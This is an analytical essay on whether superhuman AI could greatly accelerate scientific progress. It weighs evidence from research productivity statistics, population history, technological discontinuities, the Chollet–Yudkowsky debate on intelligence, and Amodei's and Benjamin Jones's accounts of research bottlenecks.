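Amodei's tenfold speedup in biology would come from adding many talented researchers, not just one. A single researcher 100 times as productive as each colleague would raise output by about 10% in a field of 1,000 people, but by only 0.1% in a field of 100,000.

This dilution was weaker in Newton's time, when few people did science, but nobody kept statistics on progress then. To double the output of a field of 100,000, about 1,000 people of this kind would have to join at the same time, which has never happened. But the number of researchers has grown enormously over the past century, and economists have studied how progress changed over that time.

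### More researchers, steady growth

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measures progress in the US economy by the growth of total factor productivity, which is how much the economy produces from given amounts of labour and equipment. It measures research effort as spending on research, software and other creative work divided by the average income of male graduates, which gives the number of graduates that the money could have hired. Research productivity is the rate of progress divided by this number.

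Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold, while productivity growth fell by a factor of slightly less than two. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year.

Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell even within single technologies, so spreading the extra researchers over more products does not fully explain why progress has not jumped. The best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971 (estimates range from 8 to 26 times, depending on which research spending counts as relevant). Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for the treatment of cancer and heart disease.

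These falls in output per researcher depend on measuring progress in percentages. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million. Measured in transistors added per year, output per researcher rose more than 150,000-fold. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper. The choice of measure matters less for the whole economy. American productivity is perhaps three or four times what it was in the 1930s, so even in absolute terms each researcher seems to add only about a tenth as much as then.

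Growth might have nearly stopped without the extra researchers, so the fact that 23 times as much research produced no faster growth supports the argument from history less than it seems to. In the 1990s Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, proposed a model in which each advance makes the next percentage gain harder. In this model, progress stays steady only while the number of researchers keeps rising, and it hasn't jumped because that number has risen gradually.

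Suppose the number of researchers grows by 4% a year and technology by 2%. In Jones's model, these rates imply that each time technology doubles, a further 1% gain becomes four times as hard. If the number of researchers suddenly rose tenfold and then kept growing at 4% a year, technology would at first grow by 20% a year. The growth rate would halve within three years, fall to 4% after about 15, and then gradually return towards 2%. Technology would eventually be about three times as advanced as without the jump.

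No country has ever multiplied its researchers by ten overnight, so nobody has seen such a jump. The calculation assumes that laboratories and equipment also grow tenfold, because Bloom's measure of effort includes spending on them. It also assumes that better technology doesn't create more researchers. With AI it might, and then growth need not fall back to 2%.

### Why each researcher achieves less

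One explanation is that researchers find the easier ideas first. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the fish that remain are the hardest to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 new drugs approved in the United States, compared with less than one by the 2000s. Thorstad expects AI research to follow the same pattern, which would make the sustained acceleration of an intelligence explosion unlikely.

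A larger workforce could still speed up progress a lot, even as research productivity falls. About 18 times as many engineers worked on improving chips in 2014 as in 1971. If a workforce of the 2014 size had started in 1971, it could have made 43 years of progress in about 14. This assumes that the difficulty of improving chips depends only on how advanced they already are, and that the engineers could have worked without slowing one another down.

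Another explanation is that each generation has more to learn before it can contribute. The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Jones who worked with Bloom) called this the "burden of knowledge" in 2009. He found that inventors were getting their first patent at older ages and that research teams were getting larger.

This is probably only part of the explanation. Starting work at 30 rather than 25 removes an eighth of a 40-year career. If an invention that once needed two specialists now needs six, output per person falls to a third. Together these changes would reduce research productivity by a factor of about 3.4, well short of 18 or 41. The burden would also be lighter for AI. Yudkowsky points out in his reply to Chollet, published by MIRI, that every new human has to learn everything from the beginning, whereas software can be copied with its knowledge intact.

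Research institutions may also have become worse. Yudkowsky blames bureaucracy for the slow pace of recent science, though he gives no measurements. But research productivity fell at commercial chip companies too, so problems in universities and grant agencies can't be the whole explanation.

Some economists deny that ideas have become harder to find. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) tracked patenting by all US firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research spending had gone up. But the firms' average growth, after allowing for growth in their patents, had fallen. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* similarly argues that markets have become worse at turning breakthroughs into productivity. However, patents are a doubtful measure of ideas, since a company can split one invention into several patents.

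*The Life Cycle of Ideas* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2026) sorted 300,000 economics articles into 90 topics. A typical topic's share of the field rose, peaked and then fell as newer topics took its place, while total output kept rising. This suggests that researchers can escape an exhausted topic by moving to a new one. But the number of authors grew by 4.7% a year and the number of papers by only 3.2%. This may be partly because economists now publish in a wider range of journals.

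Clancy's review of this debate, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, found considerable agreement about what the data show, but the disagreement over causes matters for AI. As EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out, if Bloom and colleagues are right, an economy needs more researchers, and preferably better ones, which AI could supply. If Fort and colleagues are right, AI could produce many inventions that companies are slow to use, so technology could advance quickly in laboratories with little effect on economic statistics.

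### Rising IQ scores

Average performance on IQ tests also rose in many countries, by about three points a decade during much of the twentieth century. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after the researcher James Flynn. Published averages don't show the rise because test makers regularly reset the average to 100.

A sceptic could cite the Flynn effect as evidence that greater intelligence adds little to progress. If everyone's ability rose by 15 points, the share of people who could score 145 on the old test would go from about one in 740 to one in 44. A population of the same size would then have 17 times as many such people, but progress plainly did not become 17 times as fast.

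However, the gains probably don't reflect a general rise in intelligence. They were largest on abstract puzzles and much smaller on vocabulary and arithmetic. If general ability had risen that much, the average person a century ago would have had an IQ of about 70 by today's standards. Psychologists consider a diagnosis of intellectual disability at around that level, and it's hard to believe that half the population was below it. More schooling, greater familiarity with abstract problems and better nutrition seem likelier explanations.

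It is also unclear whether the most able people gained as much as everyone else. Some studies found larger gains among low scorers, which would have added few potential scientists. And scores rose gradually over decades when schooling, universities and research funding also expanded, so nobody can tell how much any change in ability contributed to progress.

### Larger populations

Over thousands of years, progress did speed up as the number of people grew. Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) explains this by assuming that every person has the same small chance of inventing something and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people therefore produce twice as many inventions, and the growth rate of technology is *g* × *p*, where *p* is the population and *g* is each person's research productivity. Kremer also assumes that for most of history,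 technology limited how many people the land could feed. When technology improved, the population grew until people were about as poor as before.

These assumptions imply that the population's growth rate should be proportional to its size. Such growth is much faster than exponential growth, in which the rate stays constant as the population grows. Kremer's figures fit the prediction fairly well until about 1960.

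| Year | World population (millions) | Growth per year over the following period |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% |
| 1650 | 545 | 0.23% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |

From the first row to the last, the population rose about 750-fold and its growth rate about 450-fold. After 1960 the growth rate levelled off and began to fall, which Kremer attributes to people having fewer children as they became richer. The early figures are rough estimates based on archaeology, but the growth rate must have been tiny for most of prehistory, or the population would have been far larger by the first censuses.

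Population growth might only be a sign of technological progress, not a cause of it. Kremer therefore looked for places that started with similar technology and then lost contact with one another. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island. By 1500 the Old World, the largest region, had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, with cities and elaborate calendars, followed by Australia and then Tasmania. The Tasmanians had no boomerangs or spear-throwers and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

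Kremer calculates that the four surviving regions would match the order of their land areas by chance only one time in 24. This is suggestive, but the regions also differed in other ways, such as which plants and animals people could domesticate. The numbers also don't fit perfectly. Tasmania had between 0.018 and 0.074 people per square kilometre, compared with 0.026 in Australia, so Tasmania may have been more densely populated despite being smaller.

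Kremer's evidence makes it harder to believe that adding people has no effect on the pace of progress. But it is about the number of people, and his model groups together everyone "lucky or smart enough" to invent something. The evidence also covers periods long enough for inventions to spread and populations to grow, so it can't show how quickly progress would respond to a sudden increase in researchers.

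### Educated elites in France

In *Human Capital and Industrialization*, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2014) studied subscribers to the *Encyclopédie* to learn whether a small, highly educated group has influence out of proportion to its size. The *Encyclopédie* was the most important collection of scientific and technical knowledge in eighteenth-century France. One of its publishers listed how many people in each city had bought its most widely sold edition. Of the 193 cities in the study, 85 had at least one subscriber, and the rate in those cities ranged from 0.5 per 1,000 inhabitants in Strasbourg to 16.3 in Valence.

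Between 1750 and 1850, as France industrialised, cities with subscribers grew by about 67% on average and those without by about 30%. Large cities were more likely to have a subscriber, so the researchers also compared cities of similar size, and those with subscribers still grew roughly 16 to 28% more. Between 1700 and 1750, the difference had been smaller and could have been due to chance.

Places where more people could read and write were richer, but unlike places with more Encyclopédie subscribers, they didn't grow faster. Squicciarini and Voigtländer suggest that better-educated workers got more out of existing machines, while people with scientific knowledge brought in new ones. An 1840s survey of more than 14,000 French firms supports this. Firms in areas with many subscribers were more productive in industries where technology was changing quickly, but not in older industries.

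The subscribers were often wealthy, but wealth alone does not seem to explain their cities' growth, because having many noble families did not predict growth unless a place also had many subscribers. Squicciarini and Voigtländer do not claim that the *Encyclopédie* caused the growth, and they accept that culture or geography may have produced both the educated elite and the industry. Cities also grow by attracting people from elsewhere, so some of one city's gain may have been another place's loss, as when German university departments recruited one another's potential stars.

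A subscription is evidence that someone was interested in science and could afford books, not that they had a high IQ. But the French results suggest that a few unusually knowledgeable people can affect local growth without any change in the average person. Such people seem to have mattered most when there was plenty of new technology to adopt.

### Sudden jumps in technology

If progress can jump, the records of particular technologies should contain some examples. The research group AI Impacts searched for them by calculating how many years of ordinary progress each new development delivered at once. If ships had been getting 2 metres longer every year and a new one was 200 metres longer than the last, that would be a jump of about 100 years.

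AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020) examined 38 trends. It found ten events that clearly caused a jump of more than a century's progress, and 53 that caused smaller or less certain jumps. The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so technology in general probably has fewer. On average, the large, clear jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress in a trend.

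*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the causes of some sudden jumps in technological progress. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as earlier explosives because they used a newly discovered physical process. The Manhattan Project also spent about $23 billion, in 2018 dollars, to develop them. In 1987 a new ceramic conducted electricity without resistance at over 90 kelvin (about −183°C), up from a record of around 30 kelvin a year or so earlier. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't beat ships across the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The first nonstop flight across the ocean, in 1919, raised the speed record for the crossing about fourfold.

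In a few cases, one person seems to have made a large difference. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the *Great Eastern*, a ship launched in 1858 that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It ran at a loss for years, and nobody built a larger ship for about four decades. The American businessman Cyrus Field led all five attempts to lay a telegraph cable across the Atlantic, and raised new money after each failure. Grace thinks his persistence may have brought fast transatlantic messages forward by years. Neither case is much evidence about intelligence, because Field's main contribution was persistence, and although Brunel was a brilliant engineer, the ship was so large mainly because he wanted to build it.

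The size of a jump also depends on what researchers assume would have happened otherwise. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships would otherwise have grown at a steady rate. But warships had been growing faster and faster, and if that acceleration had continued, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

Jumps were much more common in single features of a product, such as a ship's size, than in measures of how well it did its job. This may help explain why progress looks smooth in economic statistics, where a jump in one feature of one product barely registers. The results also leave out most of science, including huge advances in understanding, such as general relativity, that did not set a record for speed, size or temperature.

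Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in speed. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, went from rising by 0.41 kelvin a year to rising by 5.7. Grace describes this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, some breakthroughs both bring a result forward and open up a line of research in which further gains come quickly.

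### Does science advance linearly?

Chollet (2012), in *The Singularity is not coming*, argued that exponentially growing resources produce only linear scientific progress, a claim he repeated in his better-known 2017 essay. He wrote that the number of scientists doubled about every 50 years between 1500 and 1900, and grew roughly tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century. Yet in his judgement, physics advanced no further between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940, and may have advanced slightly less.

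Chollet offered no data on how much physics had advanced, which would be hard to measure. Yudkowsky agreed that recent scientific progress has been roughly linear, but objected to the broader claim that self-improving systems can't grow exponentially in practice, calling it "Falsified by a graph of world GDP on almost any timescale." Kremer's population figures support him over the long run. The world's population grew by more than 5 billion between AD 1 and 1990, but would have grown by only about 33 million if it had kept adding the same number of people each year as it did between 10,000 BC and AD 1.

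World output is an imperfect measure of scientific knowledge because it also grows when there are more workers and factories, or when poor countries adopt technology that rich ones already have. Output can also grow exponentially while science advances linearly. If each new idea raises productivity by 1% and researchers find two a year, the number of ideas grows linearly while productivity grows exponentially. Bloom and colleagues define ideas as percentage improvements of this kind. Chollet's impression of physics and Yudkowsky's graph could therefore both be right.

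Chollet also built a simple model to explain why discovery gets harder. It has a fixed pool of 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one at a time, and each chooses the most valuable set of discoveries that one career's effort allows. In his simulations, the first researcher had an average impact of 801 points, the second 310 and the third 246.

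Chollet calls this an exponential decline, but the first drop is 61% and the second only 21%. In an exponential decline, the second drop would also have been 61%, leaving the third researcher with about 120 points. His model also uses a fixed pool, which largely guarantees that later researchers will find less. He does discuss new fields that enlarge the pool, but he assumes that they too become exponentially harder to find.

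Chollet applies similar reasoning to an AI that rewrites its own code. Each discovery speeds up the AI's research but leaves less to discover, so its progress eventually slows towards zero unless its computing power keeps growing exponentially. But he concedes that the AI could improve exponentially at first if there were enough big discoveries to make. An intelligence explosion would only need to last until AI was far beyond human ability, and Chollet's model doesn't limit how long this early phase could last.

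## Can differences between humans show what a superhuman mind could do?

Chollet argued that people with extraordinary IQs would have taken over the world if the brain were the deciding factor. This counts against superhuman AI only if the gap between an average person and John von Neumann shows what a much larger gap would do. Yudkowsky argued in his reply, published by MIRI, that the smaller gap doesn't show this.

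### Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet

Yudkowsky began by noting that Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's, or 10,000 times faster. It also can't have contained complex machinery that other brains lacked, because sexual reproduction gives children a random mix of their parents' genes. If a new mental ability requires ten genes, and half the population has each one, only about one person in 1,000 (1/2¹⁰) would have all ten. The complete ability would appear too rarely for natural selection to favour its parts. Complex abilities therefore spread only when nearly everyone already has most of the parts. Yudkowsky compared people to cars of the same make and model, which differ a little in size and trim and sometimes lack a part.

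He then applied Chollet's reasoning to chimpanzees. The cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets, so someone who had studied only chimpanzees could conclude that brains make little difference and that no animal would ever reach the Moon. Humans share about 95% of their genetic material with chimpanzees, and they have reached it. Anyone who thinks the best human shows the limits of all minds needs to explain why the same reasoning fails for chimpanzees.

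Yudkowsky's other main example was AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that the AI company DeepMind announced in 2017. An earlier version, AlphaGo, had learned from millions of moves by human experts before it beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes how it played random moves against itself at first and gradually learned which ones led to wins. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee. People had been studying Go for more than 2,000 years. Yudkowsky pointed out that no human, not even von Neumann, could have worked out the whole game alone and then beaten the world's best players.

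These examples show that the best human performance is not a limit on what other minds can do, but not how much a superhuman mind would achieve in science. Yudkowsky wrote that he was only testing Chollet's arguments, not making the whole case for an intelligence explosion.

### How science differs from Go

Go has fixed rules, so a computer can simulate it perfectly. Every game has a clear winner, and playing another takes almost no resources. A person who played ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to match AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million. AlphaGo Zero learned much less from each game than a person does, but made up for it with far more practice.

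Practice is much slower in most sciences. If each of the 4.9 million games had been a one-day chemistry experiment, 1,000 laboratories would have needed about 13 years to do them all. The results might also have been unclear, or the chemists might have been testing the wrong thing. Mathematics is more like Go, because software can check a formal proof.

Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that Go is a special case. He saw no sharp line between Go and more general problems, and argued that human civilisation also taught itself. It did, but that took many thousands of years, partly because people had to try things out in the real world. AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that a machine can do without human knowledge in subjects where it can practise quickly and easily, but weak evidence about other subjects.

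### How wide is the human range?

Yudkowsky had earlier drawn intelligence as a line, with a mouse and a chimpanzee far apart near one end and a "village idiot" and Einstein almost touching further along. If the line is right, AI might pass through the human range very quickly. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) gives the example of an AI that reaches the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's level the next day.

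Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, objected that similar brains aren't necessarily equally easy to build. She imagined a set of rocket cars, some of which barely move because their fuel tanks are broken. Repairing one might take an afternoon, but an inventor whose first home-made car is just as slow may be two centuries away from building a rocket car. Much of the variation in human intelligence may likewise come from harmful mutations that damage a very good design. If so, even a large difference between two people would be little evidence of how hard it is to design a better mind.

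The range of human performance seems wide on many tasks. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* gives the example of the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates. In one competition, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. AI Impacts (2020) also estimated how long AI took to cross all or part of the human range on particular tasks.

| Task | Part of the human range | Time taken |
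|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 50 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
| English draughts | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft (a video game) | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| Recognising objects in photographs | Untrained to trained person | 3 years |

Photographs are the exception, but the range there was narrow. The trained human level was essentially that of one researcher, Andrej Karpathy, who had practised on a few hundred images. In another visual task, diagnosing eye disease in people with diabetes, AI took about ten years just to go from slightly below expert level to matching experts, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*.

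These times also depend on how fast computers improved and how hard people tried. Go programs were already better than human beginners by 1987, but none beat a professional in an even game until late 2015. AlphaGo beat Lee within months of that, after DeepMind had put a large team and a lot of computing power into the problem. So AI can spend decades in the lower part of the human range and then cross the upper part very quickly.

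AI has crossed the range of human ability much faster in mathematics than in chess. In 2021 the best language models solved fewer than 10% of the problems in a standard set of high-school competition questions. In 2025 the best models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and by late 2026 AI had proved several famous conjectures. This took about five years, which is still far longer than a day. In 2025 Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had underestimated how long AI would take to get from an apparent village idiot to an apparent Einstein.

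The concession was only about how fast AI would cross the human range. AI Impacts compares that range with lower levels of intelligence, but Chollet's argument depends on how far intelligence can extend above it. Even if the human range is wide, intelligence could still extend far beyond it.

In chess, human ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2,800 for a world champion. The best programs are now rated around 3,600, though those ratings come from games against other programs. On this scale, the gap between the best programs and the champion is about 800 points, smaller than the 2,000 points between the champion and a beginner. But across an 800-point gap, the champion could expect to score only about one point in 100 games.

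Nobody has a comparable scale for intelligence in general. Slate Star Codex tried a measure of brain size relative to body size, which is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. This measure supports either side, because the step from chimpanzee to human is smaller than the step from mouse to chimpanzee as a ratio (threefold against fivefold) but larger as a difference (5 units against 2).

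Intelligence may also not fit on a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses the problem of placing AI on such a scale when it can be far better than people at one task and useless at another. An AI that appears to be slowly crossing the human range may be superhuman at some parts of a job and still poor at others.

### Modern brains without modern technology

The best reply to Yudkowsky's chimpanzee argument is that humans spent most of their history without rockets too. Fossils suggest that the human brain stopped getting larger roughly 200,000 years ago, but people began farming only about 12,000 years ago. For the roughly 94% of that time before farming, they lived by hunting and gathering and their tools changed slowly, even though their brains were as large as ours or slightly larger. A large human brain therefore isn't enough to produce advanced technology.

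*What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) attributes the difference mainly to the "collective brain". People learn most of what they know from others, and most inventions combine existing ideas. A larger group produces more ideas, as in Kremer's model, and is less likely to lose a skill when someone dies. A better-connected group has more chances to combine its ideas. Schoolchildren can now solve problems that the cleverest people in earlier societies couldn't have solved, because other people have already worked out fractions, decimals and zero. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* compares inventors to neurons, since a thought doesn't depend on any particular neuron.

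In laboratory experiments, participants learned to tie rock-climbing knots or copy a complicated picture with photo-editing software, and then taught the next "generation". Some could learn from several people in the previous generation, while others had fewer teachers. After ten generations, the worst performer in the well-connected group was better than the best performer in the other group, although both groups had included naturally gifted people. However, copying a known skill is different from discovering something new, and the participants probably differed much less in ability than an average person differs from von Neumann.

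Henrich and Muthukrishna also report that the number of patents per person doubled in American counties in the two decades after a railway arrived. Railway companies may have chosen places that were about to grow anyway, though better connections plausibly had an effect. As further evidence that networks matter more than geniuses, they cite discoveries that more than one person made independently, such as calculus. That example is weaker, because Leibniz, who discovered calculus independently of Newton, was also a genius.

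The long delay before farming has other possible causes, such as the unstable climate of the last ice age. But better brains still don't easily explain the enormous growth in technology since then. This matters for the chimpanzee argument because humans also far outnumber chimpanzees and can talk and write. If most of the gap between the species comes from sharing knowledge, a mind far better than ours might have a much smaller advantage over us than we have over chimpanzees.

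Yudkowsky considered this possibility in 2013. Learning to pass on knowledge may be a gain that a species can make only once. Going from sharing none of its knowledge to sharing 1% might help it more than going from 1% to 99%. But he thought it unlikely that such a young species had already made all the big gains of this kind. Human brains can't easily grasp every useful idea, since many people try to learn linear algebra and fail.

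Culture can't explain the whole gap between humans and chimpanzees either. In the twentieth century, psychologists raised several chimpanzees in human homes, and none learned to speak more than a few words. They had access to the collective brain but couldn't make much use of it. So technology seems to require both a capable brain, which the chimpanzees lacked, and a large store of shared knowledge, which prehistoric people lacked. A superhuman AI would start with most of what people have written down, so the hunter-gatherer comparison is a poor guide to what it could do.

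### What the growth of the brain suggests

Yudkowsky also used human evolution to argue that the returns to intelligence are high. The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation had let it do the same work with 19%, and further thinking brought little benefit, natural selection would have kept the energy saving and the brain would have shrunk. Instead, our ancestors' brains kept growing. Yudkowsky concluded that improvements in the brain's design had made extra brain tissue more valuable, much as people may spend more on lighting when lamps become more efficient.

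Yudkowsky also concluded from the pace of human evolution that each improvement in intelligence was not much harder than the last. If it had been, later stages should have taken far longer than earlier ones, but our ancestors' brains grew at a steady or slightly increasing rate over millions of years. Natural selection may have favoured intelligence more strongly in later periods, which would explain some of the acceleration. He argued that stronger selection couldn't have offset a steep fall in the benefit of each mutation, because mutations that bring very little benefit rarely spread at all.

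This is decent evidence that the returns didn't collapse on the way to human intelligence. It is much weaker evidence about research, because natural selection favors having surviving children, not making discoveries. If people compete with one another for status or partners, being slightly cleverer than a rival can be a large advantage even if it solves no practical problem. Yudkowsky accepts that such competition could have inflated the benefits of intelligence.

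Henrich and Muthukrishna explain the same growth differently. They think larger brains were useful mainly for learning from other people, and became more useful as there was more to learn. On this view, a bigger brain brings little benefit without more knowledge to learn, but AI systems can already read far more than any person could.

Human brains may have stopped evolving to be larger because babies with larger heads are harder to give birth to, a limit that wouldn't affect a computer. This may not fully explain it, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. Yudkowsky inferred that recent evolution had not strongly favored larger brains. He couldn't tell whether larger brains had stopped making people much more intelligent, or greater intelligence had stopped leading to many more children.

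### Thorstad's case for diminishing returns

Thorstad looks at computers instead of brains. A chip had about 3,500 transistors in 1972, and the largest had 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but computers did not become 33 million times as intelligent. Thorstad cites a review of five tasks, including chess, Go, weather forecasting and predicting the shapes of proteins. In each, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. If intelligence works the same way, an AI would need ever larger increases in computing power to make equal gains in intelligence.

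These results depend on how one measures performance. In the chess rating system, every 400-point advantage multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten. If a program gained 400 points with each tenfold increase in computing power, its rating would rise by only the same amount each time, but the ratio of its expected score to a fixed opponent's would rise tenfold. Neither measure shows how much more science a better thinker would do, so the chess figures don't show whether the returns to intelligence are low.

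Better methods can also reduce the need for computing power. AlphaGo Zero won every game against the version that beat Lee, using four of Google's specialised AI chips compared with that version's 48. Thorstad would reply that better methods also get harder to find, for machines as well as people. That seems right eventually, but it leaves open how far beyond human ability AI could get first.

Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers is stronger. Chalmers argued that Alan Turing differed relatively little from an average person in his ability to design things, yet Turing helped design a computer while the average person would have designed nothing important. He took this as a sign that a small gain in intelligence can lead to a much larger gain in the machines a designer produces. Thorstad replies that one example from the beginning of computing, when the easy ideas were still available, can't show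 that such gains would continue. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Chalmers makes the same mistake as Chollet in the opposite direction, since both draw conclusions about minds far beyond ours from differences between a few people.

### Better, faster and more numerous minds

A superhuman AI could surpass a human genius by thinking better, thinking faster or running as many copies. History offers much more evidence about some of these advantages than others. The computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains why certain people changed history. But he thought a simulated population of average people would speed up science if it was large and fast enough. Someone can therefore doubt the importance of genius and still expect AI to accelerate research.

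Differences between people are direct evidence of what better thinking can achieve, but only over a limited range. Among teenagers at the Mathematical Olympiad, those with higher scores tended to publish more mathematics later, with no sign of levelling off at the highest scores. It would be surprising if a mind slightly better than the best mathematician's achieved no more. We can only guess how much more a far better mind would achieve, because no person has ever had one.

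There may be room for better thinking even without a new kind of brain. Slate Star Codex mentions a calculation by physicist Stephen Hsu that a person with every favourable version of the genes for intelligence could be 100 standard deviations above average. This assumes that the genes' effects keep adding up far beyond anything observed, which is doubtful. But even a tiny fraction of that gain would put someone well above von Neumann.

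Nobody has thought 1,000 times as fast as other people, so history contains no direct test of faster thinking. A neuron can fire only about 100 times a second, so anything a person does in one second involves at most about 100 steps in sequence, while a computer chip can do billions. Such speed matters most when each discovery depends on the one before, because extra researchers can't work on those discoveries in parallel.

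In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers who think 1,000 times as fast but have only ordinary computers. He guessed that they might make progress 50 times as fast, since they would still have to wait for their programs to run. At that rate they would do almost a year's work in a week. Even if that guess is too high, it would take an enormous loss of efficiency to cancel a thousandfold increase in speed.

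There is more evidence about the effect of adding researchers, but human researchers are a poor model for copies of an AI system. The many researchers added in the United States after the 1930s did not make productivity grow faster, but they were not copies of the best researchers, and each had to be trained separately. If 1,000 people each take five years to master a subject, together they spend 5,000 years studying, whereas an AI system would need to learn it only once before it is copied.

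People also combine their thinking inefficiently. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from several strong players. They played far better together than any of them could have alone, but Kasparov won in 62 moves. Yudkowsky suggests that a team of AIs would do better because it could copy one member's skill to all the others. The match is only weak evidence, though, because many voters were weak players and Kasparov could read their discussions.

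AI copies could share what they learn much faster than people do, which should be a large advantage on Henrich and Muthukrishna's account. But they also found that groups can be too well connected. If everyone adopts the first decent solution, nobody develops a better one that starts out worse. Their example is electric cars, which made up more than a third of American car production in 1900 but largely disappeared for a century after Ford introduced the cheap, petrol-driven Model T in 1908. Thousands of copies of one AI could make this mistake more easily than thousands of people, because the copies would tend to start with the same ideas. Developers could reduce the risk by using different systems, or by having groups of copies work separately for a while before comparing results.

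## How far can bottlenecks limit superhuman researchers?

Thousands of copies of an AI would still have to wait for experiments to finish, however well their developers organised them. Amodei takes this problem seriously, even though he expects a great deal from AI. He compares research to an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Once it runs out of planes, hiring more pilots does little good. Economists would say that the marginal return to pilots, the gain from adding one more, has fallen. Amodei suggests considering the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and how soon.

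He expects a superior intelligence to contribute more in some scientific fields than in others, depending on five limits. He rejects both the idea that it would solve every scientific problem within days and the idea that it would add very little because progress depends on data and social factors.

### Amodei's five limits

The first limit is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and scientists often have to run experiments one after another because each builds on the last. The second is a lack of data. Particle physicists have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

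The third limit is inherent complexity. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, small errors grow exponentially. If errors grow tenfold every day, making measurements 1,000 times as precise extends a forecast by only three days.

The fourth limit is human constraints, such as laws and habits. American regulators held a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. Forethought suggests that this was partly because they have to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. The fifth limit is physical law. For example, nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

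Some of these limits delay results without reducing how many can arrive at once. Suppose a drug takes six years to test. More intelligence might not shorten the test, but with enough laboratories and patients, AI researchers could test 100 drugs at the same time. After six years, new drugs would arrive 100 times as often. This is why Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of biological progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one.

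### Research as a set of tasks

Benjamin Jones, the economist who described the burden of knowledge, turned Amodei's question into a mathematical model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He treats research as a set of tasks that all have to be done. To develop a cancer drug, for example, researchers have to find a harmful mutation, design a compound that counteracts it, and test the compound in cells, animals and people. Machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI, do some of the tasks, and people do the rest.

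In this model, the effect of AI depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how productive machines are at those tasks, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Jones represents this strength by a number, θ (theta), which determines how performance on the separate tasks combines into overall progress.

If θ is 1, progress depends on the ordinary average of performance across tasks, so excellent performance on one task makes up for poor performance on another. Teachers grade exams this way, and a student who gets 2% of the answers wrong still earns an excellent mark, but a rocket missing 2% of its parts may not fly. Lower values of θ give more weight to the weakest tasks, and at minus infinity only the weakest one counts.

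Jones usually sets θ to −1, which gives the harmonic average. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) illustrates this with a research project whose two halves each start with a productivity of 1. If one half becomes infinitely productive, the ordinary average becomes infinite, but the harmonic average only rises to 2 because the other half is a bottleneck.

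### The return to better machines

Suppose machines become λ times as productive at the tasks they already do. Jones calculates that the rate of progress rises by a factor of

(1 − (1 − λ^(−b)) × *s*)^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1).

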